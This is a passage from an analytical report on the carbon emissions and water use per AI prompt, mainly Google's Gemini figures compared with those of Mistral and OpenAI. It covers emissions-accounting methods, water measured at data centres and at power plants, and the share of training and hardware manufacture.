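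The location-based factor is also a worldwide average, so 0.093 grams is not the footprint of a prompt in any particular place. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between regions of the United States. Providers can send a request to any of several data centres, depending on where the user is and which machines have spare capacity, so it is very hard for an outsider to tell which grid powered a particular prompt. Google has not published a factor for the data centres that serve Gemini, which may be on cleaner or dirtier grids than its other data centres.

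### The case for the local grid

Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, who objected that Google's water figure leaves out the water used by power plants, also criticised its carbon method. Both believe Google should have used location-based emissions, according to the technology site Windows Central, which drew on The Verge's reporting. Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use* reports the same objection.

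The GHG Protocol's rules partly support them. A company that reports its annual emissions must show the location-based total beside the market-based one, and Alphabet does so. The requirement doesn't cover per-prompt figures, so Google broke no rule by omitting the location-based one. Still, readers need both figures in either case. Someone who sees only the market-based 0.03 grams cannot know that the prompt would have produced 0.09 grams at the local grid's average emissions rate.

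Mistral AI used the location-based method and recommends it for future audits as part of complying with the GHG Protocol's Product Standard, which covers the footprint of a product instead of a whole company. Google also cites the GHG Protocol, but in support of its market-based factor.

Mistral wants buyers to be able to compare models, and the location-based method is clearly better for this because two providers that run the same model on the same chips in the same town get the same result, whatever electricity contracts they have signed. Regulators have also doubted the alternative, the market-based method. According to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, some mandatory disclosure rules, including those of the accounting standards body IFRS, require only location-based figures.

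Calculating Google's figure on the same basis as Mistral's narrows the gap between them from about 35-fold to 12-fold, with Mistral at 1.14 grams and Google at 0.093.

### Google's defence

The market-based method is part of a recognised standard, and Google's paper gives both emissions factors, so anyone can convert the result with one multiplication. Google therefore can't fairly be accused of concealment, but many readers see the headline figure without the methods section they would need to convert it.

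A stronger argument for counting contracts is that they can pay for new clean power stations. Wind and solar developers want a guaranteed income before they build, and a long-term purchase agreement provides one. S&P Global found that such agreements make up 90% of the Google clean-energy portfolio it tracks, and concluded that they have helped finance dozens of projects. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) puts the total contracted between 2010 and 2025 at nearly 35 gigawatts. Location-based figures barely reflect this, because Google's emissions per prompt would be nearly the same under that method if it had signed no contracts and bought ordinary grid power.

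But a company can have a low market-based factor without adding clean supply, because the method assigns zero emissions to certificates from old dams as well as new wind farms. Google has contracts with both kinds of plant. One agreement, worth $3 billion over 20 years, covers 670 megawatts from Holtwood and Safe Harbor, two hydroelectric plants in Pennsylvania that have been running since before the Second World War. The money may pay for refurbishment, but most of that electricity was already reaching the grid.

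Research on the wider effect of such purchases is divided. The GHG Protocol cites several studies which found that, where renewable power is already cheap, companies can meet their targets under the present rules without contributing much to decarbonisation. It also cites research that found ordinary annual purchases effective in some settings and less costly than matching consumption hour by hour. The carbon factor cannot show whether a particular contract led to a new plant.

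### Whether clean power was available for the prompt

Brandt states that Google matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable purchases in 2025, for the ninth year running. The matching is annual under the criteria in Ernst & Young's report, although New Project Media describes it as hourly. Alphabet adds up the year's renewable electricity from its contracts, its own sites and the local grids, then divides the sum by its total consumption.

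A company can reach 100% under annual matching while using fossil power every night. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner buys certificates for 2,400 MWh of solar power, all generated in eight hours of daylight. Annual matching counts its emissions as zero. But the solar power covers only the 800 MWh used during those eight hours, and the other 1,600 MWh must come from other sources. A prompt sent at midnight therefore counts as emission-free, even though no solar panels were generating electricity then.

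The rules on location are also loose. A certificate has to come from the same market as the consumption, but companies treat the European Union, or the United States and Canada together, as one market. A wind farm in Texas can therefore cover a data centre in Virginia, although Texas runs its own grid with few links to the rest of the country. Google can match 100% of its electricity and still report 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions, probably because the boundaries between markets prevent surplus purchases in America from cancelling consumption in Asia.

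Google also publishes a stricter measure, the share of its data centres' electricity use that is matched hour by hour with carbon-free power from the same regional grid. It counts both the clean power Google has contracted and the clean power already on the grid. S&P Global reports that the share was 65% in 2025, down from 66% in 2024, and only 13% in Asia-Pacific.

As a rough calculation, if the unmatched 35% came entirely from gas plants emitting 400 grams per kWh, the average factor would be 140 grams per kWh. The electricity for a median prompt would then cause 0.034 grams of emissions, about twice the 0.016 grams implied by the estimated market-based factor for 2025. Any coal power in the mix would raise that figure. Annual matching fairly describes what Google bought over a year, but it does not show that clean power was available when and where a prompt ran.

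In 2025 Google started using certificates that record the hour when electricity was generated, as Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports, though few are available so far. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that new requirements from the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses corporate climate targets, will soon make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour.

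### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol has been revising its 2015 guidance since 2022. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it consulted the public on two main proposed changes to the market-based method. Large organisations would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and every certificate would have to come from a plant that could plausibly deliver power to where it is used.

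The proposal included several concessions. Companies below a size threshold could keep using annual matching, and a legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts. A company without hourly meter readings could estimate them from a standard load profile or spread its consumption evenly over the day. According to an early analysis, a threshold based on electricity use could exempt most of the companies that report to the disclosure organisation CDP and still subject the vast majority of the electricity to hourly matching. Google, which uses 43.6 billion kWh a year, would presumably not be exempt.

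The proposal would also change the rule for electricity that no certificate covers. Where no residual mix is available, companies would have to use a factor for fossil power instead of the grid average. This would reduce the double counting described in Ernst & Young's report, and would probably raise the reported emissions of companies that use uncertified electricity in Asia or America. For the location-based method, the proposal asks companies to use the most precise factor available free from a credible source.

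Nearly 1,100 responses arrived from 56 countries, about 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Support for hourly matching and deliverability was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Many respondents argued that the market-based method is meant to describe what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to the electricity the company uses. Others replied that without such a link, the method does not encourage investment in clean power at the times and places that lack it.

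GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of a July meeting, describes the disagreement as one between two theories of how corporate purchases reduce emissions. Under the "Three Pillars" theory, purchases help when they match consumption in time and place and pay for additional clean capacity. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, simple annual rules with wide or no geographic limits attract more buyers, whose money speeds up decarbonisation worldwide. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board supported developing a separate metric for each theory, with different claims attached to each. The board did not decide whether companies would have to report both metrics, either one, or only the stricter one.

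The two metrics could give very different results for a Gemini prompt. Hourly and local matching would usually raise a company's market-based emissions, according to the GHG Protocol. With annual matching and no geographic limits, Google could count surplus American purchases toward its consumption in Asia. Its electricity emissions might then approach zero, leaving little more than the 0.010 grams per prompt from Scopes 1 and 3.

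The GHG Protocol is merging its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol (2026) schedules another public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028, about a year later than planned. Until then the 2015 guidance stands, and Google's annual matching complies with it. For companies that want to move early, the GHG Protocol recommends reporting physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately. For a Gemini prompt, that would mean publishing the 0.09-gram figure alongside the 0.03-gram one.

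### Gas turbines at data centres

Both methods assume that a data centre buys its electricity from a grid. Many new data centres will generate their own, partly because a grid connection can take years. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that about 30% of planned data-centre capacity in the United States is due to have on-site generation, with nearly three-quarters of that generation fuelled by natural gas.

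Electricity from a turbine beside the data centre never enters the public grid, so the grid's average emissions factor does not reflect it. If the turbine emits 500 grams per kWh, an assumed but realistic value, a prompt using 0.24 Wh causes 0.12 grams of emissions. Multiplying the same energy by Google's location-based average of 345 grams per kWh gives 0.083 grams.

How the turbine's emissions are classified also depends on who owns it. If the data centre's operator owns it, the emissions are normally Scope 1, and a per-prompt calculation that covers only bought electricity would omit them. If another company owns the turbine and sells the power under contract, the emissions fall under market-based Scope 2. The operator might then be able to use certificates to lower its reported emissions, which is not possible under Scope 1. The Scope 2 treatment remains unsettled, and there is no convention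 for assigning the turbine's emissions to the customers who send the prompts.

This makes almost no difference to Google's 2025 figures, because on-site generation supplied only 0.05% of its electricity. It could matter more later, because Google has bought Intersect Power, a developer that plans data centres with power plants alongside them. Brandt also told Trellis that Google has not ruled out gas for new sites in the short term. The gap in the rules is more pressing for Anthropic, because it is relying on gas for its upcoming data centres.

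### The emissions caused by added demand

The contract-based and local-grid methods both divide existing emissions among the companies that use the electricity, which the GHG Protocol calls inventory accounting. Neither is designed to estimate how much lower emissions would be if the prompts had never been sent, which is often what people want to know when they ask about AI's carbon footprint. That estimate requires a comparison with what would have happened without the extra demand.

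The results can differ because not all power stations increase their output when demand rises. A grid might get half its electricity from nuclear plants already running at full output and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh. The average is 200 grams per kWh, so a location-based calculation gives 0.048 grams for a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh. But only the gas plants can produce more, so if millions of extra prompts raise demand, each adds emissions at the gas plants' rate, or 0.096 grams.

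Over several years the answer can change again, because lasting demand influences which power stations companies build or keep open. If a new data centre leads its utility to build a gas plant, the added emissions could exceed the location-based figure for decades. The added emissions could instead fall below that figure, and possibly below the market-based one, if the data centre's owner finances a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. Both estimates depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which cannot be measured.

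For this reason the GHG Protocol wants companies to report such effects in a separate statement, outside their Scope 2 totals. Its working group is still drafting the rules for that statement, and the consultation planned for 2027 will cover them. No AI developer has yet published a per-prompt estimate of these effects.

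## Water per prompt: cooling alone or power plants too

Google's figure of 0.26 mL for the median Gemini prompt, about five drops, covers the water that cools its data centres. It leaves out the water that power plants consume to generate the electricity and the water used to make the chips. Power plants alone would add between 0.2 and 2.4 mL, depending on the estimate.

### Where the water goes

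*Making AI Less 'Thirsty'* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Ren co-wrote, describes the common ways data centres release heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest circulates again. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so after 3 to 10 cycles the operator discharges it and adds clean water, often from the drinking supply. Other data centres use outside air and evaporate water only when the weather is very hot or very dry. Dry coolers use no water on site but usually need more electricity.

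Li and colleagues sort AI's water use into the same three scopes as carbon emissions: on-site cooling (Scope 1), electricity generation (Scope 2) and manufacturing (Scope 3). Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to cool the steam that drives their turbines. Reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams also lose water to evaporation, while wind turbines and solar panels need very little. In manufacturing, chip factories rinse silicon wafers with ultra-pure water.

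Each use can be measured as withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Google consumes 80% of the water it withdraws, so consuming 0.26 mL per prompt means withdrawing about 0.33 mL.

The gap between water withdrawn and water consumed is far wider for power plants, because many of them return most of their cooling water to the river. Li and colleagues estimate that American power plants withdraw an average of 43.8 litres per kWh but consume only 3.1. Generating the 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt would therefore withdraw more than 10 mL and consume less than 1 mL. The figures from Google and Mistral and the estimates below are all for consumption.

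### Cooling water in the Google and OpenAI figures

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a data centre uses on site for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Elsworth and colleagues subtract the water a site returns, and their figure averaged 1.15 litres per kWh in both 2023 and 2024 across the data centres that run Google's language models. Multiplying this by the 0.22 Wh that the computers use for a median prompt gives Google's figure of 0.26 mL, allowing for rounding.

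Google's WUE is fairly high. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) cites a US average of 0.36 litres per kWh for 2023 and a worldwide average of about 0.5 for Microsoft, though several other operators report 1 to 1.5. At 0.36, the median prompt would use only 0.08 mL on site. Google often cools with water to save electricity, which partly explains both its high WUE and its low PUE.

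Altman's energy and water figures for ChatGPT imply 0.95 litres per kWh, which is too low to include the water used by power plants on an ordinary grid. Li and colleagues list cooling and power-plant water for 17 places where Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, has or plans data centres. The lowest combined totals, in Texas and Ireland, are about 1.5 litres per kWh of data-centre electricity. Altman's water figure therefore fits cooling alone, unless OpenAI credited itself with wind and solar power. If it covers only cooling, adding the water used to generate electricity on an average American grid would raise it to about 1.4 mL per prompt.

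### Adding the power plants

The usual split between cooling and other uses offers one way to estimate the total water used per prompt. The IEA estimates that a large American data centre drawing 100 megawatts consumes about 2 million litres a day, over 60% of it indirectly. If Google's 0.26 mL per prompt is the other 40%, the total is about 0.65 mL. For data centres worldwide, the IEA attributes about two-thirds of water consumption to energy supply, a quarter to cooling and the rest to chip-making, which would put the total at about 1.0 mL.

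This method is weak because it assumes that Google uses the usual amount of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, when Google uses about three times as much as the IEA's world average implies. A leaking cooling tower would also raise both a company's on-site water figure and the estimate for its power plants, though the leak doesn't affect the plants.

The IEA's water volumes do not have this problem. The IEA puts the water consumption of the world's data centres at 560 billion litres a year and their electricity use at 415 billion kWh. Dividing two-thirds of that water by the electricity use gives 0.9 litres per kWh, which adds 0.22 mL to a median prompt.

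Most researchers estimate the water used by power plants by multiplying the electricity by a factor in litres per kWh. The calculation uses the full 0.24 Wh because power plants also supply the cooling equipment. At the American average of 3.14 litres per kWh, which Li and colleagues chose, power plants add 0.75 mL, bringing the total to 1.01 mL. Li and colleagues call this factor conservative and note that a 2024 report by the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives 4.35. Masley takes 4.52 from the same report.

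A United Nations University report of June 2026 implies a much higher factor, about 10 litres of water per kWh. According to Travel Tomorrow, the report estimates that data centres used 448 billion kWh in 2025 and that generating this electricity took about 4.5 trillion litres of water.

| Source of the power-plant estimate | Litres per kWh | Power-plant water per median prompt (mL) | Total with Google's 0.26 mL |
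|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, from world volumes | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| IEA, from the 60% share | 1.6 (implied) | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues, American average | 3.14 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Lawrence Berkeley, as Li and colleagues cite it | 4.35 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| Lawrence Berkeley, as Masley cites it | 4.52 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| UN University, as Travel Tomorrow reports it | 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The IEA and the UN University both expect data centres to use 945 billion kWh of electricity in 2030, but the IEA forecasts 1.2 trillion litres of water consumption, while the UN figure, as given in Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*, is 9.3 trillion. Hydropower may explain part of the difference. The IEA does not list it among the power sources whose water it counts, while Li and colleagues include evaporation from reservoirs. Their figure for Washington State, which gets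 most of its electricity from dams, is 9.5 litres per kWh, compared with 1.3 for Texas. Many reservoirs also store water for farms and towns, so how much of their evaporation to attribute to electricity is a matter of judgement.

For Gemini, a total of 1.0 to 1.3 mL per prompt seems the most reasonable estimate, because it is based on water-use factors for American grids and North America accounts for most of Alphabet's location-based emissions. Google's cooling water would then be a fifth to a quarter of the total.

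These totals are location-based, like the 0.09-gram carbon figure. A company could instead take its electricity contracts into account, as Google does for carbon. Contracts for wind and solar power would then lower its water figure, but a contract for hydropower, such as Google's agreement for the two Pennsylvania dams, could raise it, even though hydropower is also low-carbon.

### The comparison with 50 millilitres

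Google's paper describes 0.26 mL as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates of 45 to 50 mL". The 45 mL estimate is Mistral's, and the 50 mL estimate comes from Li and colleagues. Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt* reports Ren's objection that Google compared its on-site water figure with the highest totals in his study.

The study estimated that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consumes 500 mL of water for every 10 to 50 responses of 150 to 300 words, or 10 to 50 mL per response. The high end is close to the result for Washington State, 47.5 mL, of which cooling accounts for only 3.8 mL. Google's comparison uses only the top of this range, although its paper gives the range correctly elsewhere.

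Comparing each part of the Gemini estimate with the same part of the GPT-3 estimate is fairer. The Gemini column below uses the same factor of 3.14 litres per kWh for water use at power plants.

| | GPT-3 request, American average | Median Gemini prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server energy | 4 Wh | 0.22 Wh | 18 |
| Cooling water | 2.2 mL | 0.26 mL | 8 |
| Power-plant water | 14.7 mL | 0.75 mL | 20 |
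| Total water | 16.9 mL | 1.01 mL | 17 |

Gemini's water use is still lower, but by a factor of 17 rather than the 190 that Google's comparison implies. For cooling water alone, the ratio is only 8 because Google's WUE is twice the 0.55 litres per kWh that Li and colleagues used for Microsoft's American data centres. Correcting for Google's use of a median, with the same ratios of 1.8 to 2.7 as before, lowers the ratio for total water from 17 to between 6 and 9.

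The remaining gap comes almost entirely from the 4 Wh assumed for GPT-3, which is based on OpenAI's 2020 statement that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kWh. Li and colleagues consider 4 Wh an underestimate. They cite about 10 Wh for a request to Llama-3-70B, a much smaller model, on servers that had to meet response-time targets. But the batched measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, a later model of the same size, were below 0.1 Wh for the GPUs. The 4 Wh figure may be fair for GPT-3 on 2020 hardware, but it is a poor guide to the energy use of a busy service in 2025. Google was therefore right that older estimates are too high for Gemini, although its comparison greatly exaggerated the difference.

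### Mistral's 45 millilitres

Mistral's figure of 45 mL for a 400-token answer is about 170 times Google's published figure and about 45 times the fuller estimate of 1.01 mL. Mistral AI published no breakdown, but its announcement suggests that model size, computing location, hardware manufacturing and the way the study measured water may explain the difference.

A larger model uses more electricity, which raises both carbon and water. Under location-based accounting, however, Mistral's carbon figure is only 12 times Google's. If the two companies' electricity came from similar grids, the extra energy could explain a roughly 12-fold difference in water, leaving a further factor of nearly 4 unexplained.

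Location could explain the rest only under unusual conditions. Mistral's carbon figure would correspond to at most 3.3 Wh of electricity if its grid had the average emissions rate of Google's grids. Generating that electricity and cooling the machines would consume about 12 mL of water at the American average, and about 34 mL even in Washington State. For running the machines alone to consume 45 mL, Mistral would need either more water per kilowatt-hour than any place Li and colleagues list, or a cleaner grid, which would supply more electricity for the same emissions. A cleaner grid is possible, but it fits badly with Mistral's remark that its computing often took place where electricity was carbon-intensive.

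Manufacturing the hardware may add a good deal to the water used per prompt. Mistral counted manufacture and wrote that making the GPUs accounts for a significant share of total impacts, though it could only approximate this part. The effect looks smaller in the IEA's worldwide breakdown, where chip-making accounts for roughly a twelfth of data-centre water. That would be about 0.03 mL for a prompt the size of Gemini's median. However, the IEA's average covers all kinds of servers, and AI servers contain more chips than most. Li and colleagues left manufacture out of their GPT-3 estimate because there was too little public data.

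Mistral's indicator, called Water Consumption Potential, could also inflate the result. A life-cycle assessment can count water used throughout the supply chain, including in mining and fuel extraction, and some indicators weight each litre by local scarcity. Mistral reports ordinary millilitres, which suggests an unweighted volume, but its summary does not give the underlying factors. Without them, readers cannot tell whether Le Chat needs much more water than Gemini or whether Mistral mainly counted more of the water involved. Training does not contribute to the difference, because Mistral reports its water use separately.

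### Whether the figure is complete

Ren and de Vries-Gao objected most strongly to Google's omission of the water used by power plants. De Vries-Gao told Calma that Google's estimate shows only "the tip of the iceberg", and Ren accused the company of hiding critical information. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, also notes that the 0.26 mL figure excludes this water.

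Masley replied that leaving out off-site water is not deceptive if a company says so, and Google's paper defines its figure as cooling water at the start. He conceded that the comparison with 50 mL was misleading. His main complaint was about The Verge's article, which criticised the omission without telling readers how much water was missing. He calculated 1.62 mL in total, or about 32 drops. (He had rounded 0.24 Wh up to 0.3. Without the rounding, his method gives 1.34 mL.)

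Masley is right that the paper discloses the boundary, but the critics are right that the figure is incomplete. Google also treats water and carbon inconsistently. Its carbon figure includes emissions from power plants and from making the hardware, but its water figure leaves out the water used for both. The paper gives no reason for the difference. Google nevertheless called the three figures together "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint" in its Cloud blog announcement. Li and colleagues had already used a wider boundary for water, as had Mistral.

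There is a reasonable case for reporting cooling water and power-plant water separately. Data centres often draw on the same drinking-water supply as nearby homes. Power plants mostly use water unfit for drinking, from other sources, according to *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. A single total adds drinking water in one town to river water in another. This supports publishing both figures side by side, but Google published only one.

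Counting only on-site water can also make a system that uses a lot of water appear to use little or none. Microsoft projected that its planned data centres in India would use no cooling water. Li and colleagues estimate that a GPT-3 request there would still consume 19.7 mL at power plants, more than the 16.9 mL total for an average American site.

### Whether the amount matters

Even with power plants included, a prompt uses very little water compared with one person's daily total. Masley puts that total at 1,600 litres for an average American, including food, energy and home use, so one Gemini prompt uses about a millionth of it. The conclusion does not depend on his choice of factor, since someone who received 20 answers a day at Mistral's 45 mL each would use 0.9 litres, less than 0.06% of the total.

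Masley's argument covers short text prompts, but heavy use of agents consumes more water. Hausfather's coding agent used an estimated 3 kWh a day. At Google's WUE and the two American factors from Li and colleagues, that would consume about 13 to 16 litres of water, or nearly 1% of the average American's daily use. This is noticeable, but small compared with the water needed for food.

A small amount of water per person can add up to a large amount across a whole service. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* cites an estimate of 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day. If each consumed 1.4 mL, the total would be 3.5 million litres a day, about as much as 11,000 American households use by the IEA's estimate. That would be very little spread across a continent, but the effect on a town depends on how much of the water comes from its own supply, which per-prompt figures do not show.

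### Why a fleet average says little about a dry region

Google's 1.15 litres per kWh is an annual average over many data centres, and on-site use varies widely with climate and equipment. Li and colleagues list 1.63 litres per kWh for Microsoft in Arizona and 0.09 in Sweden, and they cite 9 litres per kWh for a large commercial data centre in Arizona in summer. At that rate, the computing for a median Gemini prompt would evaporate 2 mL on site, nearly eight times Google's per-prompt figure. An annual average doesn't show this summer peak, which comes when homes and farms also need the most water.

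The same volume of water also does more harm where water is scarce. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) cites an earlier study of American data centres, which found that the West and Southwest hold about 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water footprint once each litre is weighted by scarcity. Weighting also raised the share of water used on site from about a quarter of the total to more than 40%. Google's narrow figure covers this on-site water, but it averages across locations, so it doesn't show how much was used in dry places.

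In a simulation, Farid and colleagues found that stress-adjusted water per request varied 11.8-fold between sites, from 0.098 to 1.155 mL-equivalent. Most of that spread comes from the water-stress weight, which the researchers set between 1 for places with no water stress and 11 for the most stressed. Different weights would give a different ratio, so the result illustrates how much location can matter but does not measure the harm.

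Local supply figures are more concrete than a worldwide average per prompt. *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations* reports that data centres accounted for less than 0.5% of Virginia's water withdrawals in 2023, but can take 30% or more of the local supply in at least a couple of small American municipalities. It also cites a Bloomberg analysis that found about two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. In Mesa, Arizona, a Google data centre received permission to use up to 5.5 million cubic metres a year despite a long drought, according to Travel Tomorrow. That is the permitted maximum, and figures for actual use would be more useful to residents.

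Under a framework Google adopted in 2023, all its new data centres in areas of high water stress are to use air cooling in normal operation. Elsworth and colleagues expect WUE there to approach zero as older sites retire. This would reduce the demand on local drinking water, but air cooling generally uses more electricity, so some of the water use would move to power plants. Google's published figure would include the saving on site but not the increase at power plants.

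## Training and hardware manufacture

A model causes emissions before anyone sends it a prompt. Its developer has to train it, and factories have to make the chips and servers. Assigning part of these upfront costs to a single prompt takes one division:

- share per prompt = upfront impact ÷ prompts served over the model's life

Calculating each prompt's share of the upfront impact of training and hardware manufacture requires the size of that impact and the number of prompts the model will serve, and both are hard to obtain. The upfront impact depends on which experiments, failed attempts and factories a company counts. Nobody knows the number of prompts until the developer retires the model, so a company that reports earlier has to forecast it. If a better model replaces the old one sooner than planned, each prompt's share is larger than forecast. Developers of open models never learn the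 total number of prompts.

### What Mistral's 20,400 tonnes include

Of the three companies that have published per-prompt figures, only Mistral has also published a figure for training. Mistral carried out its life-cycle assessment with Carbone 4 and ADEME, using the Frugal AI methodology of AFNOR, the French standards body. Mistral says the assessment also complies with the GHG Protocol's Product Standard and with ISO 14040 and 14044, the international standards for life-cycle assessments. Only a summary is public, and it is ambiguous about what the training figure covers.

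The summary gives 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent. It labels these totals the footprint of "training Mistral Large 2", but dates them "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". Usage should not affect a training figure, and Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before January 2025. The 18 months may include time spent developing the model.

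Mistral AI's totals probably cover both training and use. ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* and The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* both interpret them that way. The infographic published with the totals supports this reading, since it assigns 3% of the emissions to users' devices and a small share to the network traffic that carries prompts and answers. It attributes 85.5% of emissions to running the servers for "model training & inference", without separating the two. Willison (2026) considered Mistral's report the best data available but regretted that it lacked this split.

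Mistral's other figures limit how much of the 20,400-tonne carbon total can come from use. Each 400-token answer accounts for 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, so 4.1 billion answers would account for all 660 kilograms. That many answers would have emitted 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the carbon total. The real share must be lower, because the metals in the chips used for training also count toward the 660 kilograms. Unless earlier answers had a very different footprint from the published one, more than three-quarters of the carbon total came from training and other upfront work. Labeling that total "training" is therefore imprecise, but not badly wrong.

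The comparison may also help explain Mistral's high water figure. Per gram of carbon, a Le Chat answer consumes 2.9 times as much water and 4.3 times as much antimony equivalent as the model's overall total. This would happen if Le Chat ran on lower-carbon electricity than Mistral used for training. Mistral's remark about carbon-intensive regions might then apply mainly to training, and a cleaner grid could explain more of the 45 mL per answer than it first seemed to.

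### Dividing by an unknown number of answers

At 1.14 grams per answer, 20,400 tonnes equals the inference emissions of about 18 billion answers. The table divides Mistral's totals by different numbers of answers and counts each total entirely as upfront impact.

| Answers over the model's life | Upfront carbon per answer | Upfront water per answer | Carbon including 1.14 g for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
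| 1 billion | 20.4 g | 281 mL | 21.5 g |
| 10 billion | 2.0 g | 28 mL | 3.2 g |
| 18 billion | 1.1 g | 16 mL | 2.3 g |
| 100 billion | 0.20 g | 2.8 mL | 1.3 g |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 g | 0.3 mL | 1.2 g |

Removing the largest possible contribution from use would lower the break-even point for carbon from 18 billion answers to about 14 billion. The break-even point for water is only about 6 billion answers because each answer uses so much water.

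Mistral has not said how many answers Large 2 gave. At the 2.5 billion queries a day cited for July 2025, ChatGPT would reach 18 billion in about a week. An upfront impact like Mistral's could be negligible for a service of that size, but it might make up most of the footprint of a model with few users.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, an August 2026 white paper by the carbon-accounting software company Watershed, estimates training emissions for a hypothetical customer that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model and processes 17.6 billion tokens. It assumes that training emitted 10,000 tonnes and that the model will process 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training therefore adds 0.1 grams per thousand tokens, or 1.8 tonnes for the customer, which is between 32% and 56% of the customer's total.

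Both ends of the 32% to 56% range assume lifetime use of 100 trillion tokens, although the paper's summary attributes the range to uncertainty about lifetime use. The 32% is 1.8 tonnes out of 5.4, with electricity emissions calculated from the local grid. The 56% is 1.8 tonnes out of 3.2, using Google's lower energy use and market-based emissions. When the paper varies lifetime use from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, training's share falls from 83% to 5%.

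The middle of that range may not be the best guess. If a single model handled all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion queries a day, at 500 tokens per query, it would process more than 900 trillion tokens in two years, which would put training near 5%. But OpenAI divides that traffic among several models and replaces them often, so each one processes fewer tokens.

The 10,000-tonne figure is also uncertain. It is based on the 11,390 tonnes that Meta reported for training Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and training larger models emits more. Meta's figure covers the GPUs' electricity but not the electricity used by the rest of the server or for cooling. It is also location-based, and Meta reports zero market-based emissions for the same training because it buys renewable energy.

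Even so, the example shows that training could matter for Google's figure. At 0.1 grams per thousand tokens, training would add 0.05 grams to a prompt and answer totalling 500 tokens. That is more than the 0.033 grams Google reports for everything else, and about half of the 0.093 grams calculated from local grids.

### Epoch AI's 0.6 watt-hours

Ostrovsky does not say how much of Epoch AI's July 2026 figure of 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot comes from developing the model, or how Epoch AI calculated that share.

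Subtracting Epoch AI's February 2025 estimate of 0.3 Wh for answering a GPT-4o query from the 0.6 Wh does not give a reliable figure for development, because the two estimates are 17 months apart and concern different models. Answering alone could easily take more or less than 0.3 Wh in 2026.

Company spending provides a rough check on training's share. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Even if all the rest had paid for computing to serve customers, and none for staff, training would have been 42% of computing spending. If energy use was proportional to spending, and free chatbots had a similar split, training would account for at least 0.25 Wh of the 0.6 Wh.

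This calculation probably overstates the training energy per prompt. In a company growing as fast as Anthropic, much of one year's training is for models that will answer far more prompts the next year. Free chatbots also spread their training energy over far more users. The 0.6 Wh figure is useful as a cautious total for an ordinary message, but it isn't directly comparable with Google's 0.24 Wh or Altman's 0.34 Wh because it includes more than the energy used to answer.

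### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, developers test different data mixtures and settings on smaller models. Some runs fail or produce models that are never released.

The most detailed measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded the power drawn by the GPUs used for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They multiplied the readings by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2.

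| Part of Olmo 3's development | Emissions (tonnes CO₂e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 | 16% |
| Hardware manufacture | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

A developer that reported only the final runs would have published less than a sixth of the total. Excluding data generation, which ran on a different supercomputer, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU time, up from about half in the institute's earlier study of simpler models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages in modern training, each of which needs its own experiments.

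Reasoning models take more energy to train. In their last stage of training, they generate many long trial answers to problems with checkable solutions, and the software adjusts the models to make successful answers more likely. After the training stages the two versions shared, the larger reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as the ordinary version. Most of that energy went into generating the trial answers, which is the same work as answering users' prompts, so a company has to sort its computing by purpose to keep training out of a per-prompt figure.

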